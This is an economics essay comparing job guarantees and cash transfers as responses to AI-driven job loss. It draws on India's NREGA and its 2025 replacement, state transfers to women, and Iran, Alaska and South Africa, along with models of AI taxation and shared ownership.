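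The last row is the weakest of my comparisons in one respect, because LibTech India leaves out several small states. The true fall was therefore larger than 7 per cent.

The official total also jumped by more than 20 crore person-days in the five weeks after 20 August, when it was only 11.29 crore. Either hiring picked up sharply after the sowing season or officials entered a lot of earlier work late. A statement in late October repeated September's total, so it is unclear how much work was done in the autumn.

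Central government sources blamed July's fall partly on the sowing pause and delays in switching to the new law, according to Moneycontrol Hindi (2026). The pause can explain only some of the fall, because only about five states reportedly stopped work that month. Half of India's districts were short of rain, which should have increased demand for work. But employment was already falling before the new law took effect. Sinha found that employment in April to June 2026, when NREGA still applied, was the lowest for that quarter in twelve years.

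The ministry replied that it had offered work to more than 98 per cent of the households that asked. NREGA's records looked just as good when surveys found widespread rationing, so this figure is a poor guide to how many people wanted work.

Pay has risen by less than the government announced. Official daily rates range from Rs 300 to Rs 450, according to IANS's *10.88 crore active workers registered under 'VB-G RAM G' scheme* (2026), but IANS's *Workers listed under VB-G RAM G job scheme touch 10.88 crore* (2026) reports that workers received an average of Rs 283. That is 6 per cent more than NREGA workers got in 2025-26, but less than the lowest official rate. Supervisors may have measured less output than the full wage requires, or paid for some work at older rates. The 2.23 crore households that had found work by late September worked an average of 14 days and earned about Rs 4,000 each.

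Access also depends on identity checks. In May 2026, about 9.5 million active workers had not completed the electronic verification that kept their old job cards valid. LibTech India (2026) found that in some places, people who could not complete it were refused work, including migrants who were away when officials visited.

The new law has not ended false records either. In October the Congress politician Jairam Ramesh cited a media investigation in Beed, a drought-hit district of Maharashtra. Reporters found nobody working at five sites where official papers listed thousands of labourers, according to CGKhabar's *MGNREGA की जगह VB-G RAM G योजना* (2026). Ramesh's party has an interest in the new law failing, and five sites are a tiny sample, but the government cited this kind of fraud as a reason for replacing NREGA.

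### Cash for women in Indian states

While NREGA shrank, Indian states competed to give women money. Two states ran unconditional transfers to women in 2022-23 and twelve did by 2025-26, according to the think tank PRS Legislative Research, which put their cost in 2025-26 at about Rs 168,000 crore, or 0.5 per cent of GDP. The central government expected to spend only Rs 88,000 crore on NREGA that year.

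Elections explain much of the growth. Madhya Pradesh began paying women Rs 1,000 a month in 2023, a few months before the BJP won re-election there. Maharashtra's ruling coalition introduced Rs 1,500 a month in the summer of 2024 and won by a landslide that November. Its opponents had promised Rs 3,000, but voters may have found money they had already received more convincing than a larger promise.

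Maharashtra scaled back the scheme after the election. Its coalition had promised to raise the payment to Rs 2,100, but its next budget kept it at Rs 1,500. The budget set aside Rs 36,000 crore, although the state had earlier estimated a full year's cost at Rs 46,000 crore. In mid-2025 the state suspended payments to about 26 lakh recipients whom it judged ineligible. Many probably were, but the state had paid them before the election. The scheme survived with fewer recipients, and inflation was slowly reducing the payment's real value.

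Cash transfers do not guarantee re-election, but they can survive a change of government. Andhra Pradesh's ruling party spent heavily on transfers and won only 11 of 175 seats in 2024. It had paid Rs 15,000 a year to mothers who sent a child to school. The new government dropped the scheme's name and paid nothing for a year, then started a similar payment for every schoolchild in the family. This transfer had a condition attached, but it shows that a party can find it easier to rename a rival's transfer than to abolish it.

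Most of the women's schemes had not faced a change of ruling party by 2025, so their record is much shorter than NREGA's. Few give women a legal right to the money, and a state government can change the amount or eligibility rules without passing a law.

### Inflation in Iran, budget fights in Alaska

Iran has tested a nearly universal cash transfer for much longer. In December 2010 the government cut subsidies for fuel and bread, sharply raising their prices, and began paying each person 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $45. The payments came to more than a quarter of a typical household's income. They survived two changes of president. In 2014 the government asked better-off people to give them up, but only about 2.4 million of the more than 70 million recipients did.

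The government did not raise the payment as prices rose. At a steady inflation rate π, a fixed payment keeps this share of its value after n years:

1 / (1 + π)ⁿ

A cash payment fixed in amount keeps 61 per cent of its value after ten years of 5 per cent inflation, but only 16 per cent after ten years of 20 per cent inflation. Iran's inflation was often above 20 per cent, and by the early 2020s its original payment bought roughly a tenth of what it had at first. In 2022 the government introduced larger payments, mostly for poorer households, when it removed other subsidies.

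India's central government has paid Rs 200 a month towards the pensions of poor people in their sixties and seventies since 2007. Prices have nearly tripled since then, so the payment has lost almost two-thirds of its value without any minister having to announce a cut. Some states add much more, but pensioners who rely on the central payment alone bear the full loss.

Alaska's dividend had stronger protection. The state has paid it to residents every year since 1982 from a fund protected by the state constitution. A formula in state law tied the payment to the fund's earnings. In 1999, 83 per cent of voters rejected a plan to spend some of those earnings on government services. But oil revenue later fell, and the state had no income tax. In 2016 the governor vetoed half the money for the dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state's highest court ruled the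 next year that legislators could set the amount in each budget, regardless of the formula.

The constitution protected the fund's capital from politicians but not the dividend, which has since competed with schools and other services for the same money. Nearly every resident still qualifies, but the 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one in 1982 and worth less than a third as much after inflation.

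### South Africa's temporary grant

South Africa started with the weakest promise. In May 2020 it offered 350 rand a month, about $20, to unemployed adults with no other support, and said the payments would last six months. The government let them lapse in 2021 and restored them a few months later, soon after deadly riots. It then extended them repeatedly. The grant also survived the 2024 election, when the ruling African National Congress lost its majority and formed a coalition with its main rival.

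About eight million people were receiving the grant by then, in a country where roughly a third of the workforce was unemployed. Ending it would have taken money from all of them. By keeping it temporary, ministers avoided a permanent commitment and limited its cost. They did not raise it until 2024, and then by only 20 rand, so by 2025 it had lost about a sixth of its purchasing power. Applicants also had to show an income below 624 rand a month, less than the official estimate of what enough food costs. In January 2025 a court found that the rules unlawfully excluded people who needed the grant, and the government appealed.

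Of these cases, this grant most resembles support for displaced workers, because it went to working-age adults without jobs. Its history suggests that such a payment can last without a permanent law. But recipients could not plan a year of training around it because they didn't know whether it would continue.

### Whether voters would rather pay for work

President Roosevelt believed that taxpayers would support relief more readily if recipients worked for it. Polling is consistent with his view. In the American survey described earlier, about three times as many people wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment with well-paid jobs as with income support. In 2016, 77 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a basic income.

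Voters seem to object to paying people who they think could work but won't. The political scientists Lene Aarøe and Michael Bang Petersen asked Danes and Americans about a man on welfare. In both countries, people mostly supported helping him when told that he had worked steadily until an injury forced him to stop, and were much less generous when told that he was healthy but unwilling to work. A clerk whose bank replaced her with software is more like the injured worker, so voters might accept giving her cash, at least while they believe she is looking for a job.

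People who receive cash can view it differently from the taxpayers who fund it. Marco Manacorda and colleagues studied a cash programme in Uruguay whose conditions officials did not enforce, comparing households just poor enough to qualify with those just above the cut-off. Households that received the money were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to favour the government. In India, too, parties have won elections with payments to women despite general disapproval of "payment for nothing". Tamil Nadu presents its transfer as a woman's right and as recognition of her unpaid work at home, which makes it look less like a gift.

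Governments can also claim credit more easily for cash transfers than for guaranteed work. A woman in Maharashtra who receives a monthly deposit knows which government sent it. An NREGA labourer worked on a project run by a village council, funded by the central government and supervised by the state, and could reasonably have thanked or blamed any of the three. None of this shows that voters prefer cash to guaranteed work, because no Indian election has offered them a choice between the two at the same cost.

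### What protects a programme

An automatic link to prices does the most to protect a benefit's real value, and it is easy to include when the law is first written. NREGA's wage kept up with rural prices under governments of both parties, while Iran's payment and India's central pension did not. Indexation does not secure access to work, however, and NREGA workers had too few days of employment even though their wage was protected.

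The source of the money matters most when revenue falls. Alaska had a large dedicated fund and still cut its dividend when the state ran short. Iran's higher fuel prices did not raise enough to cover the payments the government had promised. A tax on AI companies could be just as unreliable if their profits swung widely or they moved elsewhere. When two levels of government split the bill, each can also blame the other when the money stops, as workers in West Bengal found.

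A large number of recipients makes a programme politically risky to abolish, but protects it less against gradual cuts. Around five crore households were still working under NREGA when Parliament voted to replace it. That may be why the government offered 125 days of work instead of closing the scheme. A programme limited to workers displaced by AI would start with far fewer supporters. They would be better educated and easier to organise than most farm labourers, but concentrated in a few cities and industries.

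Job guarantees also face opposition from employers who want cheap labour. In 2011, under the Congress-led government, India's agriculture minister asked for a halt to NREGA work during the busy farming season. The 2025 Act provides for this halt, and PIB lists "prevention of wage inflation" among its benefits to farmers. The more a guarantee raises wages for labourers outside the programme, the more it costs their employers. Cash transfers also raised wages in Kenya, but they brought employers more customers, and a landowner would find it harder to connect higher wages to his workers' transfers than to a nearby council worksite.

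Recipients can also detect a cut in cash transfers more easily than a cut in a job guarantee. A woman whose Rs 1,500 fails to arrive knows that day, as do her neighbours if they weren't paid either. A labourer whom the council turns away may never learn whether it lacked money, lacked projects or was unwilling to help. If nobody wrote down her request, she will also be missing from the official record of people who asked for work.

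## If demand for human labour falls for good

Most of the support described so far, whether work or money, is based on the assumption that displaced workers will eventually find other jobs. If AI permanently lowers what employers will pay for human labour, a job guarantee becomes a permanent source of work and cash transfers become people's main income.

The number of people in guaranteed jobs stops growing once as many leave each year as join:

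people in guaranteed jobs = people joining each year ÷ share leaving each year

Suppose a million Indians a year lose office jobs and take guaranteed work. Enrolment would level off at two million if half the people in the scheme found private jobs each year, but at ten million if only a tenth did. At Rs 327 a day for 300 days a year, plus materials and supervision, ten million jobs would cost about 0.45 per cent of GDP. India could probably afford that, but people who stay for decades will want training, promotion and pensions, which village worksites don't offer.

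The cost of cash transfers rises much faster. Rs 1,000 a month helps a family that also has a wage, but paying a billion adults Rs 8,200 a month each, roughly what a service or sales worker earns, would cost 27 per cent of GDP.

Automation may not replace all human labour. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) presents a model in which wages keep a stable share of national income as long as some essential tasks still need people, because workers move into those tasks and their labour there is scarce. The share falls towards zero only if AI can do every essential task. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines four scenarios for the United States, and the one with the most job losses ends with 6 per cent fewer workers. A government could plausibly offer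 work to most of the people no longer working in that scenario, but it could hardly do so for a whole population.

### Paying people whether or not they work

*Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) considers the extreme case in which machines can do any job for less than it costs to keep a worker alive. New jobs could still appear, but they would not pay enough to live on.

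In their model, a person needs an amount c₀ to survive, could earn w by working all the time, and receives T from other sources, such as savings or a government payment. If T + w is less than c₀, she cannot survive even if she works all the time. Above that level, she should work only as long as the extra income is worth more to her than the free time.

Suppose survival costs Rs 100 a day and competition from machines has cut a labourer's possible earnings to Rs 60. If the government pays her Rs 40 a day, she can just survive by working all day. If it pays her Rs 300, she might reasonably decide that another Rs 60 is not worth a day's work. If the government made her work for the Rs 300, it would take up her day to produce something worth Rs 60.

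Korinek and Juelfs conclude that as machines produce more, people should gradually stop working, starting with those who produce least and like their jobs least. NREGA did roughly the opposite by offering hard manual work to the poorest. That was easier to defend in India, where the poorest had almost no other income and their labour still had value. Self-targeting would also fail once nobody had earnings to give up to join the scheme.

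People who enjoy their work could carry on even if it produced nothing anyone would buy, and a basic income would let them. Korinek and Juelfs see a reason for the government to pay people to work only where workers or employers overlook some of the benefits. In simplified form, the right subsidy is

subsidy = benefit to other people + benefit to the worker that she underestimates

A company might automate a job without considering how losing that job affects social ties or political stability in the town. A lonely man might turn down a job that would make him happier. The subsidy can also be negative, which makes it a tax, for instance when commuters hold one another up in traffic.

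Even where such benefits exist, Korinek and Juelfs object to making income conditional on work. People disagree about what work is good for, so a work requirement lets some people impose their view on others. There may also be better ways than work to provide company and routine. Retirement suggests that people can live well without a job if nobody expects them to have one. German research cited by Dynan and colleagues found that long-term unemployed people became much more satisfied with life when they retired.

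But attitudes may take a generation to change, and Korinek and Juelfs accept that in the meantime governments may want to support jobs for people who want them. Their argument, like Kasy and Lehner's, is a stronger objection to workfare than to a voluntary job guarantee.

### Which guaranteed jobs would still make sense

A day of NREGA-style work that pays Rs 327 also costs about Rs 218 in materials and supervision. Suppose a machine could do a day's worth of drain clearing for Rs 50. If the worker would get her Rs 327 either way, having her do it instead adds Rs 218 and saves Rs 50, for a net cost of Rs 168. The work would be worthwhile only in the few cases where its other benefits, to her and her neighbours, exceed Rs 168 by enough to make up for her effort.

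Dynan and colleagues argue that lasting public jobs should be easy to expand without much training or capital, should give workers a sense of purpose, and should not replace many private jobs. Modern construction does not qualify because it needs skilled workers and machinery. Some kinds of care could qualify, because many people will want care that they cannot afford. Dynan and colleagues expect machines to do more of this work but demand for human carers to stay high. Visiting an old person who lives alone might easily meet these criteria, since it needs little equipment and part of its value comes from the visitor being human.

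Korinek and Juelfs use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that humans keep only because people prefer a human to do them. These jobs depend on customers who can tell a person from a machine, still prefer the person when the machine does the job better, and have enough money to pay. *Transformative AI*, a lecture at the Bank of England (Korinek, 2026), lists human connection, religious practice and the oversight of AI among the more lasting roles for people. It lists trust in human workers and knowledge that nobody has written down among the temporary ones, and a nurse's job includes some of both.

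The need for customers with money is a reason to combine cash transfers with a job guarantee. If old people had a good basic income and preferred human carers, they could hire them without a job guarantee. A widow in Bihar with Rs 1,000 a month could not afford to, so the government would have to fund her care. But it could not give a caring job to everyone who asks for guaranteed work, because some will be unsuited to looking after anyone, so a scheme would still need other jobs.

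Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, also favour jobs for now. They want governments to create work for everyone able and willing to do it, but think a UBI might make sense if labour becomes redundant. They point out that public spending on care, education and infrastructure can employ unskilled people and help the poor, and suggest that it may be less open to corruption than transfers. In Andhra Pradesh, however, far more was stolen from NREGA wages than from pensions, although money spent on schools may be harder to steal than wages.

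Americans' preference for guaranteed jobs over cash is weaker when the question assumes that jobs have gone. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey that asked 12,000 people to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. Some 39 per cent preferred guaranteed public jobs and 31 per cent a universal monthly payment. Jobs had a much larger lead in the poll described earlier, which asked about AI unemployment in general. The wording differed, so the comparison is only weak evidence that support for cash would grow as jobs disappeared.

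### A simulation of France to 2050

*Exploring policy responses to labour-saving technologies* (D'Alessandro, Distefano and colleagues, 2025) compares a job guarantee, a basic income and shorter working hours in a computer model of the French economy. The model tracks what each industry buys from the others and how money moves between households, companies and the government. New technology arrives partly at random, so the paper reports the median of 500 runs of each scenario.

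In the simulation, technologies that save a lot of labour became more likely to appear from 2023 onwards. With no new policy, this raised unemployment in 2050 by about 1.5 percentage points and cut workers' share of income by 2.3 points. The table shows the 2050 results of adding one policy at a time. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 100, where one person has all the income.

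| Policy | Details | Unemployment | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Faster automation only | Above 11.6% | 35.2 |
| Job guarantee | Up to 300,000 unemployed people hired a year, at the minimum wage | 5.6% | 29.0 |
| Basic income | €5,580 a year for working-age adults, replacing some benefits | 11.6% | 31.3 |
| Shorter hours | Full-time week cut from 35 to 30 hours on the same pay | 9.6% | 32.5 |

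The basic income reduced inequality fastest, but the job guarantee reduced it more by 2050. Each left the government with a deficit of about 6 per cent of GDP, even with a wealth tax of up to 5 per cent. Shorter hours reduced the deficit because employers paid for them. Combining the guarantee with the basic income pushed the deficit to 11 per cent of GDP. When shorter hours were added to that combination, the deficit was 7.3 per cent and the Gini index fell to 25.9.

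Several of these results follow closely from the model's assumptions. Only the job guarantee lets the government hire unemployed people directly, so it was likely to do best on unemployment. Output in the model depends on how much people spend, which favours any policy that gives them money. The wealth tax accounts for part of the fall in inequality under the guarantee and the basic income, and the shorter week had no such tax. Employers also pay about 17 per cent more for each hour of work under the shorter week. The model lets companies respond by choosing technology that needs less labour, but many more might do so where AI could replace a whole team cheaply.

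The simulation is most useful for understanding fairly fast automation in a rich country. In it, unemployment rises by 1.5 percentage points, which is far from the end of paid work. It applies poorly to India, where most workers have no contract that sets their hours and the government would struggle to collect a large wealth tax.

### When needs rise and revenue falls

Redistribution is easiest when the people who gain from AI pay taxes in the same country as the people who lose. Korinek and Stiglitz fear that many developing countries will lose overall, because they export cheap labour and natural resources, and AI could reduce demand for both. A country that funds public jobs from oil could therefore lose revenue even if AI replaced none of its workers. A few companies in a few powerful countries may collect most of the profits from AI.

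A hypothetical small country has 1,000 workers. Two hundred do customer support for a foreign company, earn Rs 25,000 a month and pay a fifth of it in tax. The other 800 earn Rs 10,000 a month and pay a twentieth in tax, mostly on what they buy. The foreign company then replaces 100 of its support staff with AI, and the government pays each laid-off worker Rs 5,000 a month. The laid-off workers spend less locally, so the other 800 earn 5 per cent less.

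| Rs lakh a month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from support staff | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Tax from other workers | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Payments to people out of work | 0 | −5.0 |
| Left for schools, clinics and roads | 14.0 | 3.8 |

When a tenth of the country's workers lost their jobs, the money the government had left after paying for their support fell by almost three-quarters. Each lost job costs the government Rs 5,000 in lost tax and another Rs 5,000 in support.

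A job guarantee paying the same Rs 5,000 would cost about Rs 8.3 lakh including materials and supervision, leaving only half a lakh for other services. Paying Rs 5,000 to all 1,000 workers would cost Rs 50 lakh, nearly six times the remaining revenue. Of the three options, the government can come close to affording only cash for the 100 people who lost their jobs, and officials would need to know who those people are.

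The foreign company used to pay those 100 people Rs 25 lakh a month. If the AI costs Rs 5 lakh a month, the company's profit rises by Rs 20 lakh. A 25 per cent tax on that increase in the company's home country raises Rs 5 lakh, the same amount the workers' country lost in tax on their wages.

### Taxing AI that comes from abroad

A poorer country also loses money when its own companies pay foreign developers for AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models this for a country like Britain that imports its AI. In the model, taxes on company profits, robots and computing power largely miss the developers' gains, because the money leaves as licence fees. A 10 per cent levy on AI revenue earned in the country taxes those gains wherever the servers are, and raises about 3.7 per cent of national output. A 30 per cent tax on the outgoing fees raises about 3.9 per cent, though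 tax treaties usually cap the rate well below 30 per cent.

If developers respond to the levy by supplying less AI, output in the model eventually falls by about a fifth, although Wossnig treats that figure as illustrative. The United States has also objected to existing taxes on digital services, and a small country would find American pressure harder to resist than Britain does.

A 10 per cent levy on AI revenue would raise 3.7 per cent of output only if that revenue were about 37 per cent of output. If Indian customers spent 1 per cent of GDP on AI, the levy would raise 0.1 per cent of GDP, less than a quarter of the cost of ten million guaranteed jobs. It would raise nothing for the country in the example, where no AI is sold. Support staff there lost their jobs to AI that a foreign company uses abroad to serve foreign customers.

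Growiec and colleagues doubt that taxing AI use can raise much money for long. They expect software to become plentiful and most income to go to the owners of scarce hardware, such as computers and robots. Wossnig assumes instead that the owners of AI models can keep charging high fees. If competition drives those fees down, poor countries will pay less for AI but also collect less from taxing its use.

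Taxing profits may not slow the layoffs either. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) uses a simple model in which companies choose how much to automate to maximise profit. Taxing all profits at 25% does not change which level of automation is most profitable, and neither does paying out the revenue as a basic income, but a tax on each automated task would. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of such proposals, mentions research on South Korea's "robot tax", which worked through tax credits for investment in automation and may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs. But South Korea could apply it to factories on its own soil, whereas India cannot apply such a tax to an American bank that stops buying support from Bengaluru.

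### Owning part of the machines

Korinek and Juelfs suggest starting a small UBI now and linking it to non-wage national income, so that it grows as machines replace workers. Suppose India divided 2 per cent of that income equally among its people. If GDP is Rs 2.5 lakh per person and half of it is non-wage income, each person would receive Rs 2,500 a year. If GDP per person doubled and the non-wage share rose to 80 per cent, the payment would reach Rs 8,000. But the payment would hardly grow if foreigners owned most of the machines, because profits that belong to foreign companies are not part of India's national income.

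One argument for giving people shares as well as, or instead of, a tax-funded income is that a government can tax companies only within its reach, while a shareholder receives dividends wherever the company does business or moves. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank proposals by how much control they give citizens over the capital that produces the income. A UBI gives citizens little control beyond their vote. A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder, and universal basic capital gives people shares of their own.

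Trammell and Ho also discuss the worry that people whose labour nobody needs would lack political leverage, because workers won votes and welfare partly by being able to strike. A job guarantee would not restore that leverage, since a strike by people doing work that machines could do would inconvenience few employers. But Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic, because rich countries already support many old and disabled people whose labour has little market value.

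They do not address where the money would come from, which is the main obstacle for a poor country. To pay every Indian Rs 12,000 a year from a 4 per cent return, a fund would need about Rs 3 lakh per person, or 120 per cent of GDP. If its returns only kept pace with economic growth, building it by saving 1 per cent of GDP a year would take 120 years. An idea cited by Growiec and colleagues would be quicker. Large companies would give shares to a public fund in proportion to their sales in the country, so they could not avoid contributing by moving their headquarters. India might have the bargaining power to demand this because so many customers live there, but Malawi probably would not.

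### Sending money across borders

Most plans for a "universal" income cover only one country. Korinek and Juelfs calculated in 2022 that paying every person in the world $100 a year would cost $790 billion, almost exactly what the ten largest companies earned in 2021. That $100 is about a third of what adults receive each year in the Kenyan villages where a basic income is being paid for 12 years. Limiting the payment to the poorest billion people would cut the cost to $100 billion. Korinek, who is now also affiliated with the Anthropic Institute, still says the problem of distributing income is most severe at the global level.

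No world body can levy such a tax, and Korinek and Stiglitz note that governments mainly look after their own citizens. The two economists propose changing how countries divide up the tax on multinational companies. Companies can now avoid tax by manipulating the prices their branches charge one another. A formula would instead share a company's worldwide profit among the countries where it operates.

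The choice of formula could matter more than the principle. Suppose a company makes $100 million in profit, with 2 per cent of its sales and 30 per cent of its staff in Kenya. A formula based on sales lets Kenya tax $2 million of the profit, while a formula that weights sales and staff equally lets Kenya tax $16 million. But if AI then replaces all the Kenyan staff, the taxable amount under the second formula falls to $1 million when Kenya needs the money most. A formula could protect Kenya by counting past employment, though rich countries would have little reason to agree.

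Korinek and Stiglitz would also let developing countries use patented technology free or on easier terms, since inventors earn most of their money in rich countries. This would reduce the fees poor countries pay, without a new tax or fund. It may help less with AI, because developers can keep their methods secret instead of patenting them.

Korinek and Juelfs mention aid and charity as ways for the winning companies and countries to share their gains. Foreign donors can fund either policy, as they do with Ethiopia's public works and GiveDirectly's payments in Kenya and Malawi. Cash is easier to provide from abroad, because a charity can pay people by phone but needs local officials to run thousands of worksites. But donors can stop at any time, and a laid-off worker in Nairobi can't vote against a foreign government that cuts her income, as she could against a Kenyan one.
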